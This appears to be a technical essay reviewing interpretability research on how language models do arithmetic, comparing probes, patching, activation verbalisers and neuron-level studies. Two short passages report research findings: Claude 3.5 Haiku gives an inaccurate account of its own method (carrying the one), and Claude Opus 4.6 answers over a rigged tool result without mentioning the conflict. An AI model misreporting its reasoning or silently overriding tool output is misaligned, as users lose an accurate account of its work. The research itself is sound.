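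An operator also doesn't need to become readable the way an answer does. The model has to write the sum, so the sum must eventually take a form that the unembedding can decode, but the model never has to write "+". Information about the operator only needs to change what later MLPs do with the operands, so it can take any form those MLPs can use. The lens can therefore show that an operator, operand or other input token is readable at some layer, but it takes patching to find out when the model starts to use the information.

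### Probes that succeed where patching fails

Probes can err in the opposite direction and find an answer too early. In the Qwen case, a linear probe trained at each layer predicted the output digit. The layer 20 probe was right 50.8% of the time, though it was only about as confident as the layer 5 probe.

A probe can predict the last digit of a product with about 50% accuracy even if the model hasn't multiplied. If either operand ends in 0, so does the product. If one ends in 5, the product ends in 0 when the other operand is even and 5 when it is odd. These rules cover 36 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. For the other 64, knowing whether the product is even or odd leaves four equally likely digits, so guessing among them is right in 16 cases on average, which brings the total to 52%. A linear probe can learn all of these rules from the two operands stored separately, so the result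 at layer 20 is weak evidence that the model has started to multiply.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, give a clearer example of a quantity that probes can find but the model doesn't use. They trained small ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the correct output is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

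For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the quotient is 15.94, which rounds down to 15. Dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15, so the answer is 15. The three trained models answered 99.83% of new problems correctly on average.

The formula suggests that the model calculates $B^D$, divides, rounds down and takes the remainder. Linear probes at the position of $D$ could predict the rounded quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. But this doesn't show that the model learned these steps, because the quotient was already substantially decodable from the same networks before training, when their weights were random.

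Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions received from the position of $D$, at every layer, with values from another prompt. If the other prompt differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the models always kept their original answer. If it differed only in $D$, the answer changed to match the new $D$ in 99.84% of cases. The answer positions therefore receive the value of $D$ from that position but don't use the quotient there. The models could still calculate a quotient at the answer positions, since they combine most of the information about $N$, $B$ and $D$ there.

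This is better evidence against use than the weak patching effect at layer 20 in Qwen. When only one layer is patched, the model may get the original information again at a later layer, but replacing the values at every layer rules that out. If a probe succeeds and a patch at every layer fails, the quantity is available at that position, but the model doesn't use it from there to produce the answer.

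### Asking another model to describe the state

The fourth method uses an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's internal state in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the type used on Qwen. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives one state in place of a token in its prompt and writes a short description of that state. A second model, the reconstructor, then predicts the state from the description alone.

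Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original state, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average state. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always giving the average scores 0. The verbalisers for Anthropic's models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

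This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that verbalisers often make false claims about the text a model is reading, and that claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specific details. This is a problem for arithmetic, where the digit is a specific detail. They worry most that a verbaliser could infer things the state doesn't contain. A verbaliser made from Qwen can do simple multiplication, so it might work out an answer itself.

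The open verbaliser for Qwen reads layer 20. For 7 × 24 = 168, it described a different problem before each digit: 9 × 12 = 108 before the 1, 2 × 8 = 16 before the 6, and 12 × 14 = 168 before the 8. Each substitute result has the right digit in the right position, counting from the left. Across the problems in the post, the digits matched 90.5% of the time, compared with 15% when the author shuffled the results.

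The verbaliser is therefore much better at predicting the digit than the linear probe at the same layer. It may be reading information that a linear probe can't, or it may be finishing the multiplication. The author thinks it needs to do only a little arithmetic, because the right digit is among the probe's top three guesses in 90% of cases. But getting that close may require no multiplication. For last digits, the rules for 0, 5 and even numbers would put the right digit in the top three 84% of the time, and the model would need to multiply only to choose among the remaining candidates.

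### Editing the description

The author tested whether the descriptions match what the model uses by editing them. For example, the author changed every "6" to "7", used the reconstructor to convert the edited text back into a state, and inserted that state into Qwen. Qwen switched to the intended digit in only about 5% of cases. Adding the difference between the edited and original states, scaled by a large multiplier, worked in a minority of cases, but often broke Qwen's output before the digit changed.

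An inserted state with no influence would leave the original digit in place, so the 5% should be compared with a rate close to zero. The paper compares it with a random rate of 10%, so its conclusion that the edit steers the model away from the new digit doesn't follow.

The failed edits aren't strong evidence that the descriptions are wrong, either. In Batson's patching experiments, even real states from other problems had little effect at layer 20, so a perfect edit there should fail too. The reconstructor may also be too imprecise. In a separate test on competition mathematics problems, the reconstructions for Qwen were further from the true states than a constant average was. When only one number in a problem changed, the reconstructions barely reflected the difference.

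The choice of layer also affected edits in Anthropic's models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to try to make a model that was planning to rhyme with "rabbit" plan to rhyme with "mouse" instead. In Claude Opus 4.6, adding the difference between the two reconstructions worked about half the time, and replacing the state outright didn't work. In Claude Haiku 3.5, replacing the state worked consistently with a verbaliser trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. For Qwen, the obvious next step is to train a verbaliser at layer 24 and repeat the edits there.

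When a description contains the right digit but editing it doesn't change the model's answer, the researcher should first swap in real states at the same layer. The failed edit counts against the description or the reconstructor only if those states change the answer.

### Who did the multiplication?

Qwen's mistakes offer another way to check whether the verbaliser does the arithmetic. If the verbaliser did the multiplication correctly on its own, its descriptions should point to the right digit even when Qwen writes a wrong one. Qwen wrote a wrong digit in 137 cases. The description hinted at that wrong digit in 88 of them (64%) and at the correct digit in only one (0.7%).

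The reported 11-fold difference between 0.7% and the shuffled baseline of 8% is exaggerated. A description that points to the wrong digit usually can't also point to the right one, so a correct hint was realistically possible in only 49 cases. At 8%, we would expect about four correct hints among these by chance, so finding just one isn't very surprising. The 64% figure is more informative.

This makes it unlikely that the verbaliser solves the problems correctly and independently. But because the verbaliser started as a copy of Qwen, it could still make the same mistakes, as the author acknowledges. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues insert the state at a large scale, which they think lets it pass almost unchanged through the verbaliser's early layers to layers that can read it. Those layers could then continue the multiplication much as Qwen's own would, and arrive at the same wrong digit even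 if Qwen had not yet computed it at the layer the state came from.

The test also includes cases where Qwen had written a wrong digit earlier in the answer. In those cases, the verbaliser may be responding to the earlier mistake, so a cleaner test would use only the first wrong digit of each answer.

An arithmetic example from Claude Opus 4.6 shows a more reliable way to use verbalisers, which is to take a hypothesis from their descriptions and test it with a separate causal method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model a problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and later relied on that result. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much internal features affect an output. A feature for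 "ends in 91" was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

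## Whether the late layers calculate the answer, look it up or receive it

Patching showed that by the end of layer 17, the final position in Llama 3 8B holds all the information needed to produce a sum, although the sum doesn't rank first in the logit lens until several layers later. But patching the whole vector doesn't show whether the final position received the operands or a finished sum. If it received the operands, the layers at that position must produce the sum from them, whether by recalling a stored answer, by adding, or by something in between.

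### Does another position send a finished answer?

Mamidanna and colleagues tested how little information Llama 3 8B can pass between positions and still do arithmetic. They mainly used problems of the form A + B + C, with numbers from 0 to 100, and restricted the model in three stages. They number its 32 layers from 0.

1. In layers 0 to 14, no position learns which numbers are at the other positions.
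2. In layers 15 and 16, the final position can read all the others, but each of the others can read only itself.
3. From layer 17 on, the final position can also read only itself.

In the last two stages, every position can still read the marker at the start of the text. The model fails without this marker, but the marker comes before the numbers, so it contains no information about them.

Blocking attention is enough for the last two stages. The first is harder, because the early layers also do general work, such as registering that the prompt is an addition. The researchers therefore run these layers normally on many prompts and replace the vector at each position $t$ with an average:

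$$\tilde{x}_t = \mathbb{E}\big[x'_t \;\big|\; \text{same token at } t\big]$$

The average is taken over prompts that have the same operators and the same token at that position, but random numbers elsewhere. In 36 + 59 + 20, the averaged vector at "59" still represents a 59 that is the second operand of an addition, but it contains no information about the 36. Four simpler ways of isolating the tokens, such as blocking attention in the early layers, left the model unable to solve any of the problems.

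The paper's score is faithfulness, the share of the problems solved by the full model that the restricted model also solves:

$$F = P(\text{restricted model correct} \mid \text{full model correct})$$

Faithfulness stays high with up to 15 layers of averaging and drops sharply at 16. Two layers of transfer are then enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.995. In this restricted model, only the last position ever has information about more than one of the numbers, so no other position can add them.

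This shows that the final position can do all the adding, but not that it normally does. The unrestricted model could also work out the sum at C and copy it to the end. In another test, the researchers stopped the final position from reading the other tokens at one chosen layer and left the rest of the model intact. Doing this at layer 15 caused a large drop in performance on every task. But the final position would need that attention just as much if it were receiving a finished sum.

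There are better reasons to think this is the usual route. A backup route that the model rarely used would be unlikely to solve 99.5% of the problems. The attention heads are also evidence for it. The restricted model keeps an accuracy of 95.5% with only five of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16. Three important heads each attend mainly to a different operand, and their attention patterns are very similar in the full model. If the full model copied a finished sum from C, heads that read A and B would serve little purpose.

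Probes of the unrestricted model also support this. Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer and position of Llama 3 8B to pick the answer out of 1,000 possible numbers. The probes succeeded only at the final position, from layer 16 on. A linear probe can add two numbers that a vector stores separately, so the failure at the second operand's position suggests that this position holds neither the sum nor both operands in a form that a linear probe can use.

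The same restricted model does less well on some other problems:

| Problem | Faithfulness, Llama 3 8B | Faithfulness, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| A − B − C | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| A − B + C | 0.312 | 0.967 |
| A + B | 0.854 | 0.771 |
| A − B | 0.987 | 0.889 |
| A × B | 0.710 | 0.503 |
| A ÷ B | 0.887 | 0.779 |

The score of 0.312 means little, because the full Llama 3 8B solves only 30% of those problems. Oddly, A + B scores lower than A + B + C, possibly because of the prompt format. The two-operand prompts have no spaces and end in "=", and when the researchers wrote the same additions as "The sum of A and B is", faithfulness rose to 1.000. The fair comparison for multiplication is therefore addition in the same format, which scored 0.854.

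Multiplication still loses more than addition in both models. Some products may require an earlier exchange between positions or more layers of transfer. The low score doesn't show that another position calculates them.

In GPT-J, transfer takes longer. The best restricted version averages over nine layers, allows transfer in eight layers (9 to 16) and reaches only 0.647 on addition. Using different methods, Kantamneni and Tegmark found most of the heads that carry operands to the last token in GPT-J in layers 9 to 14, so the two studies agree fairly well on when the operands arrive.

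Mamidanna and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the full and restricted versions of Llama 3 8B. In both, the right answer is not often among the top three tokens until about layer 24, eight layers after the last transfer. In the restricted version, the final position attends only to itself and the start marker during those eight layers, so the answer must have formed at that position.

The lens also decodes the right answer from the outputs of two attention heads, in layers 26 and 28. Both heads attend mostly to the start marker, which can't contain the sum, so they probably aren't bringing in a finished answer from another token. Kantamneni and Tegmark found five heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 24 to 26, that take the sum from the last token and write it to the output. The two heads in Llama may do the same.

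### What would count as looking the answer up

Once the operands have arrived, the MLPs at the final position do most of the remaining work. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, and its output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i n_i(h)\,v_i$$

where $n_i(h)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, which depends on how well the incoming vector $h$ matches a pattern, and $v_i$ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion. In this sense every MLP looks things up, since each neuron pairs a pattern with a stored output. To separate lookup from calculation, we have to ask how many problems each pattern covers.

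A model that looks up whole answers can't use its entry for 36 + 59 to solve 37 + 59, so it needs thousands of entries to cover the 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. A model that calculates gets the answer by combining components that each apply to many problems, such as all those whose answer is odd. It may still look up parts of the answer, just as a person adding on paper remembers that 6 + 9 = 15.

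If a model looks up its answers, removing the entry for a whole problem should make it fail on that problem but still solve neighbouring ones. If it calculates them, removing part of the calculation should cause similar errors on all problems that share a property. If the calculation produces an intermediate quantity, a researcher should also be able to change that quantity and predict the new answer.

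### Many neurons that each match a simple pattern

Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to measure the effect of individual neurons. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic, as measured by a logit-based score. They matched 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one simple pattern. Some neurons respond when an operand is even or falls in a certain range. Others respond to the result. For example, one neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range.

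On this account, the answer to 36 + 59 comes from overlap between neurons that each raise the logits of many numbers. As an invented example, suppose that one active neuron does this for 80 to 99, another for 90 to 110, and a third for all numbers ending in 5. Only 95 gets all three increases, while 85, 94 and 105 get two each.

The causal evidence comes from removing neurons. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons from several patterns that fit the same problem did much more damage than removing the same number from patterns that didn't fit it. We would expect this if the model calculates the answer, because the damage depends on a property that the affected problems share.

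Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that it is neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. The 91% is limited evidence for this, because they chose the patterns after looking at the neurons and counted a 60% overlap as a match. They acknowledge that their categories reflect what people can recognise. The removals are stronger evidence, because they would have failed if the patterns were unrelated to what the neurons contribute.

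Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons handle arithmetic written in symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format in three Llama 3 models and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. In Llama 3 8B, they replaced the other MLP neurons from layer 16 on with their average values, and the shared neurons recovered nearly all of the addition and subtraction score. Removing only the shared neurons quickly lowered the score, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

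They also collected problems that the model solved when they were written as code or text but got wrong when they were written as symbols. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions, and 80–85% of the multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from how active the shared neurons are, not from a separate circuit for each format. But both runs solve the same sum, so the copied activations may simply contain the answer. The test shows that these neurons carry the result, but not why the run with symbols failed. Attention may have delivered poor information about the operands.

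It is less certain that shared neurons have the same function in every format. Only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons matched exactly the same kinds of pattern in all three formats, and for the other operations only 20% to 25% did. The kinds of pattern each neuron matched still overlapped across formats well above chance, so many of the neurons seem to have similar but not identical functions.

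These results also help explain why Mamidanna and colleagues' restricted model solved almost no word problems or Python prompts. Naganna and colleagues' probes first detected the answer at the final position in all three formats, and their accuracy first passed 50% at layer 19 in each. The restriction therefore probably prevents the early layers from working out what the text asks for, rather than blocking arithmetic that the model does elsewhere for these prompts.

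### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the same stage in terms of their helix, the combination of circles and a line for size with which GPT-J represents numbers. A number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi a/T$ on the circle with period $T$, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 36 + 59, it works like this:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum on this circle | What follows about the answer |
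|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is close to 95, or to 195 |

To turn these positions into a token, the model has to score every candidate $s$ by how well it fits all the circles. If the circles count equally, the score is

$$\sum_{T} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\,(s-a-b)}{T}\right)$$

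The right answer, 95, scores 4.00. Its neighbours 94 and 96 score only 1.12, mainly because they are on the opposite side of the circle for odd and even. Among the other numbers below 100, 85 comes closest, with a score of 3.81. Without the line for size, 195 would tie with 95.

An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), had found periodic patterns, with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, in the outputs of the last 15 layers of GPT-J and Phi-2. This finding doesn't show that the models use these patterns. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether they do by replacing the vector at "=" with a reconstruction built only from the line and circles for $a+b$. At some layers, this restored the right answer better than one that kept the 27 main directions in which the real vectors vary.

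They also used path patching in GPT-J, which helps separate calculating the answer from translating it into logits. MLPs 14 to 18 affect the answer mostly through later layers, while from layer 19 on, more of the effect goes directly to the logits. MLP 19 could still be doing the addition, however.

The inputs to the neurons are more decisive evidence. In layers 14 to 18 they depend mostly on $a$ and $b$ separately, and from layer 19 on mostly on $a+b$. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the numbers in the incoming vector, so, like a linear probe, it can't track the last digit of $a+b$ if the vector only stores $a$ and $b$ separately. Some earlier part of the model must have combined them.

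I expect this to hold up better than the peak in patching effects at layers 19 and 20, which led Stolfo and colleagues to place the calculation there. It also fits their finding that the outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 still depend on the operands, since those layers would be partway through the addition.

The account has a gap in the middle, though. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use identities such as

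$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\,\cos b - \sin a\,\sin b$$

but they couldn't isolate this step in the model. They also found that the code for $a+b$ has a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which they attribute to its different type of MLP.

### An addition module in Llama 3.1 8B

The Llama models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from the incoming vector. One value can depend on $a$ and the other on $b$, which gives the kind of product used in the identity above. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traces this step to a single MLP, at layer 18 of 32. Goodfire, an interpretability company where some of the researchers work, calls this MLP an addition module.

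They studied plain sums along with questions about hours, weekdays and months, such as which month comes six months after August. For each quantity, they trained a small set of directions in the residual stream so that exchanging only those directions between two prompts would exchange the quantity:

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

Here $h_o$ is the vector in the run that the researchers change, $h_c$ is the vector from the other prompt, and the columns of $R$ are the trained directions.

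Just before the layer 18 MLP, exchanging the input month or the number of months changed the answer as predicted in more than 95% of cases. Just after it, success for the input month fell by about 80 percentage points, while exchanging the result worked almost every time. The vector before the MLP therefore contains two inputs that can be changed separately, and the vector after it contains a result, which is close to a direct observation of calculation. The evidence is weaker for plain sums, where exchanging an operand before the MLP worked only about 60% of the time. Earlier layers may already have partly combined the operands.

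Trained directions can also change an answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Inserting a result from one task into another is a useful check, because the researchers trained the directions for each task separately. When they inserted the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the 14th month counting from January. Inserting the result of "six months after August" into a sum tended to produce 14. Results from questions whose answer is March produced 3 or 15, depending on the underlying sum. If the model had stored the answer to each question about months, it would not need to distinguish 3 from 15.

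Over 60% of these exchanges from months to sums worked if an answer of 114 also counts as 14. The extra hundred is expected, because numbers that differ by 100 have the same position on every circle that Feucht and colleagues found, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds when it works with months, because those sums are always small.

In the layer 18 MLP, 28 neurons (0.2%) write strongly to the directions for the sum. They fall into separate groups, one for each period. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero instead left accuracy at 86%, with most of the errors on problems where both operands were large. At least one of the 28 always has a negative activation, so some of the drop to 24% may come from giving it a value it doesn't normally take.

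Two of the neurons handle odd and even. When the researchers removed only those two, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. The score for 36 + 59 predicts the same error. Without the circle of period 2, the lead of 95 over 94 shrinks from 2.88 to 0.88, while its lead over 85 doesn't change. If the model looked up whole answers, it would be hard to explain why the error affects every problem in the same way.

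Steering gives weaker support. Feucht and colleagues moved the vector to a new position on the circles and got the month for the new sum, but only after making the circles ten times larger than normal. A state that far from normal could override whatever else the model uses. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a short account of the work, calls the explanation compelling but incomplete because the circles had to be enlarged. A follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), found that fine-tuning sharpens the existing circles at layer 18, but this too is only a correlation.

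### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves 36 + 59. They replaced its MLPs with a larger set of features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Most of these features are inactive on any given prompt, and the researchers traced how the active ones affect each other at "=".

They found two paths that run in parallel. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the paths to get 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

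This process doesn't carry a one from the units to the tens, because the rough sum already includes the carry. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, so its own explanation is poor evidence of what it does. The rough sum does have to be accurate. If it were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be off by ten. The closest wrong answer on the circles is also off by ten, and Qwen3-4B makes the same kind of error when it gets a carry wrong.

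The researchers tested the paths by reversing features, which means setting them to the negative of their normal value. Reversing the features for the last digit of 36 changed the answer to 98 and left the path for rough size mostly intact. Reversing those for the last digit of 59 gave 91. Doubling the other number's last digit doesn't explain both answers, because 9 + 9 ends in 8 but 6 + 6 ends in 2. Reversing the feature for the pair 6 and 9 spread the prediction over about five numbers, roughly what one would expect if only the rough sum remained.

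The feature for a 6 and a 9 is a lookup in the narrow sense, an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. The model uses this entry in many contexts, such as a list of citations where it has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* (1959 + 36 = 1995). When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect such entries. Suppose a unit becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero, and its inputs describe the two operands separately. If $f(a,b)$ is that weighted sum, then

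$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A unit that detects every sum of 5 must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the unit is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. Detecting exact sums therefore requires an intermediate step, and entries for pairs of digits provide one.

This constraint also applies to the features that replaced the MLPs, so they would need such intermediate entries even if the model itself multiplied two readings, as Llama's gated neurons do. The reversals show that the features affect the answer, but the table of digit pairs could partly be an artifact of the method. Outside researchers can't check this because the model's weights aren't public.

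### Do the accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same components. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 matches one of Nikankin and colleagues' patterns, follows a wave of period 10, and would fit well on the last-digit path in Claude. Similarly, neurons for ranges of results and the position on the circle of period 100 can both serve as the rough sum.

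They also agree that none of the models seems to look up 36 + 59 as a whole, because the components apply to many problems and damaging them causes errors that follow a pattern. The models do appear to look up parts, such as the last digit of 6 + 9. I would call this calculation from memorised parts, although Nikankin and colleagues place it between an algorithm and memorisation.

Feucht and colleagues can swap the sum right after layer 18 in Llama, while the Anthropic researchers found almost no features for the complete answer until the last layers of Claude. Both results can be true even of a single model, though they seem to conflict about when the sum exists. If one set of directions holds the last digit and another the approximate size, together they determine the sum before any single feature represents it. Later layers still have to combine them into a token, which would explain why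 the answer appears so late in the lens's output. On this reading, the layers where the answer emerges mostly translate a sum that the middle layers have calculated.

The accounts differ on how regular the mechanism is. If the model rotates numbers around circles, removing the circle of period 10 should do similar damage to sums of every size. A collection of separate patterns could have gaps, so the damage could be much greater in some ranges than in others. Some components don't fit the circles, such as the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found for problems with two identical operands and Claude's features for sums that start with a 9. The circles may therefore be the most regular part of a less regular mechanism.

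The circles also explain addition better than multiplication. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the vector at the operand with a reconstruction from the line and circles, and measured how much this raised the right answer's logit. For addition, the reconstruction raised it by 7.21 and the real vector by 8.34. For multiplication by 1.5, the figures were 5.16 and 7.86, and a reconstruction from the main directions of variation did better than the line and circles, at 6.65. The model must therefore use information about the number that the circles don't capture.

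## Intermediate results in problems of more than one step

In a problem with two steps, the model may calculate a number that it never writes. To answer "a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2; a?", for example, it could work out b = 5 and then add 1, or combine the 1, 3 and 2 directly. If it calculates the 5, it could do so as soon as it has read b's equation, or only at the last position. Intermediate results are harder to find than answers because the model never has to turn them into a token.

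### Two versions of one study

In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) studied whether models that write out their reasoning before answering, in steps such as "b = 3 + 2, b = 5", have already solved parts of a multi-step problem when they start writing. They trained a linear probe for each variable at every token position and layer, and counted a variable as computed at the first position where any layer's probe was more than 90% accurate.

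The paper's conclusion changed between versions. The published version appeared in 2026 as *LLMs faithfully and iteratively compute answers during CoT*, where CoT (chain of thought) is the model's written reasoning.

| | Early version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe for b before the reasoning | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| Best probe for a before the reasoning | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| When the model solves b | Before it writes | While it writes |

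The choice of test problems probably explains much of the drop. In the early version, each test problem was a new combination of names, numbers and signs, but b's equation alone has only 110 possible forms if b is a single digit. Each form therefore appeared about 90 times in the 10,000 training problems. If the model's state contains a code for the pair "3 + 2", the probe can memorize that this code goes with 5. In the published version, training and test problems share no arithmetic expressions, so a probe can succeed fully only if the state represents 5 in much the same way for 3 + 2, 4 + 1 and 7 − 2.

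The early version also reported that probes could read, with 99% accuracy, a variable that wasn't needed to answer the question. Kudo and colleagues took this as a sign that the model solves every equation it is given, but a probe that had memorised the pairs would give the same result.

They also tried patching. In the early version, they replaced the states at the last digit of b's equation and at the next token, from layer 12 up, with states from a problem that had a different last digit. The final answer changed to match in all 2,000 test problems. This doesn't show that those states contained b, because they contained the new digit, which the model could have used to calculate b while writing. When the researchers forced the model to keep the original written steps, the final answer always matched those steps.

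### A copied digit that an ordinary probe can't read

A probe accuracy of 50.5% doesn't show that b is missing either. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) tested what a failed probe means by looking for a digit that the model only has to copy from the question.

The test used word problems, each in ten versions that differed only in the last digit of one number, for example from 40 to 49 stickers. All other tokens were identical, so any difference between the ten states at the last prompt token must come from that digit. Subtracting the average of the ten removes everything the versions share:

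$$\tilde h_{q,d} = h_{q,d} - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d'=0}^{9} h_{q,d'}$$

Here $h_{q,d}$ is the state for question $q$ with digit $d$. Shalev Merin trained a linear probe on these differences and tested it on kinds of questions that were not in its training data. The probe identified the digit with an accuracy of 0.92–0.97 in Ouro-1.4B and average accuracies of 0.79–0.88 in three other models. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, had an accuracy of only 0.12–0.27, where guessing gives 0.10.

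More training data helped, but not enough to close the gap. With about 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached 0.52, but only at the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and it reached at most 0.29 at that model's other layers. The digit seems hard to read because it changes the state so little. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten versions of a question is only 5–7% of the spread between questions.

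The probe on differences needs all ten versions, so it can show that a digit is present but can't read one from a new prompt. It also detected information that wasn't needed for the answer. When the prompt included a sentence about red benches in a park, the probe could identify the colour almost perfectly at the last token.

These results make probes weaker evidence about whether the model has computed b. If a probe can miss a digit that is certainly there, its failure to find b is poor evidence that b is absent. A probe that succeeds may itself be calculating b from the inputs, if information about all of them is present at the last token.

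Which of the two errors is more likely depends on the prompts. In bare additions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", only the numbers vary, and an ordinary probe reads both operands at 0.96–1.00. Most arithmetic studies use prompts like this, so their more likely error is that the probe does part of the calculation.

### Three tests for a calculated value

Shalev Merin therefore proposes a series of tests. The most important check whether the state holds more than copies of the inputs, whether the extra information depends on the operation, and whether the model uses it.

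Suppose the state contains the operands $a$ and $b$ only separately, as $f(a)+g(b)$. A linear probe then gives each candidate answer a score that is the sum of a number that depends on $a$ and a number that depends on $b$. A second probe can learn the best scores of this kind from the digits alone, and its accuracy is the copy ceiling. If the probe on the model's state does better than this, the model has combined the operands in some way.

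The probes predict the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by 5. The last digit of $a+b$ would be a worse choice, because $a+b$ and $a-b$ are always both even or both odd, so a state that represents one also gives partial information about the other.

**Dependence on the operation.** A model can combine two digits without adding them. If the state has a separate code for each pair of digits, a probe can read any function of the pair from it, including a random one. The next test therefore compares problems that differ only in the operation, such as "gave her 13 more stickers" and "took 13 of her stickers". After removing the copies of the inputs from the states, it measures the share of the remaining variance that each candidate value explains. With $V_+$ for this share in addition problems and $V_-$ in subtraction problems, the score is

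$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(V_+(a+b) - V_+(a-b)\big) + \big(V_-(a-b) - V_-(a+b)\big)\Big]$$

If the model represents sums more strongly whatever the problem asks, the first difference grows and the second shrinks by the same amount, so the preference cancels out. Passing requires both differences to be positive and $I$ to be at least 30% of the average share explained by the value the problem needs. This threshold is based on 420 sets of artificial states made by mixing the inputs without calculating anything, where the highest ratio was 19%.

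An earlier version of this test compared probe accuracies, and it failed on a known case. Qwen2.5-7B must have calculated b by the time it is about to write it, but at that point probes could decode even random functions of the two digits with an accuracy of 0.99–1.00, so the correct operation could not score noticeably higher.

**Use.** The last test is a subspace patch, which replaces a state only along certain directions, with values from another problem. Feucht and colleagues used this kind of patch on addition in Llama, with trained directions. Here the directions are those along which the average state differs between values of b.

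These directions also carry some information about the digits that b depends on. Exchanging them can therefore insert a different digit, from which the model calculates a different b. The patch would then appear to show that the model used a stored b. To prevent this, Shalev Merin first removes from this set the directions that encode the copied digits. In problems with short written reasoning, exchanging b's directions changed the b that the model wrote in 30% of pairs without this removal, but in only 2% with it.

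Removing the copy can also remove part of b, because the model may represent b partly along the same directions as its inputs. In small transformers trained for the purpose, a version of the test that kept only 26–44% of a value's directions missed the value in two of five models, although all five used it. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that a model doesn't use a value, unless most of the value's directions remain.

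### Checking the tests where the answer is known

The best check uses facts instead of arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B completed the sentence "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is" for 1,038 cities. The model needs the country to find the capital, but never writes the country's name. Shalev Merin swapped the model's internal states at layers 8, 12 and 16 between prompts about cities in different countries, and counted how often the answer became the other country's capital.

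| What the patch replaces | At the city's last token | At the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 85% | 0% |
| Directions for the country, without the copy | 79% | 0% |
| Directions for the city's name | 0% | 0% |
| Random directions | 0% | 0% |

At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier can read the country with an accuracy of 0.92–1.00 from layer 12 on, but replacing the country's representation there has no effect. The model seems to retrieve the information from the city's token later, since patching that token still has an effect after layer 20 but no longer does by layer 24. A researcher who relied on the classifier would have located the country at a position where the model doesn't use it.

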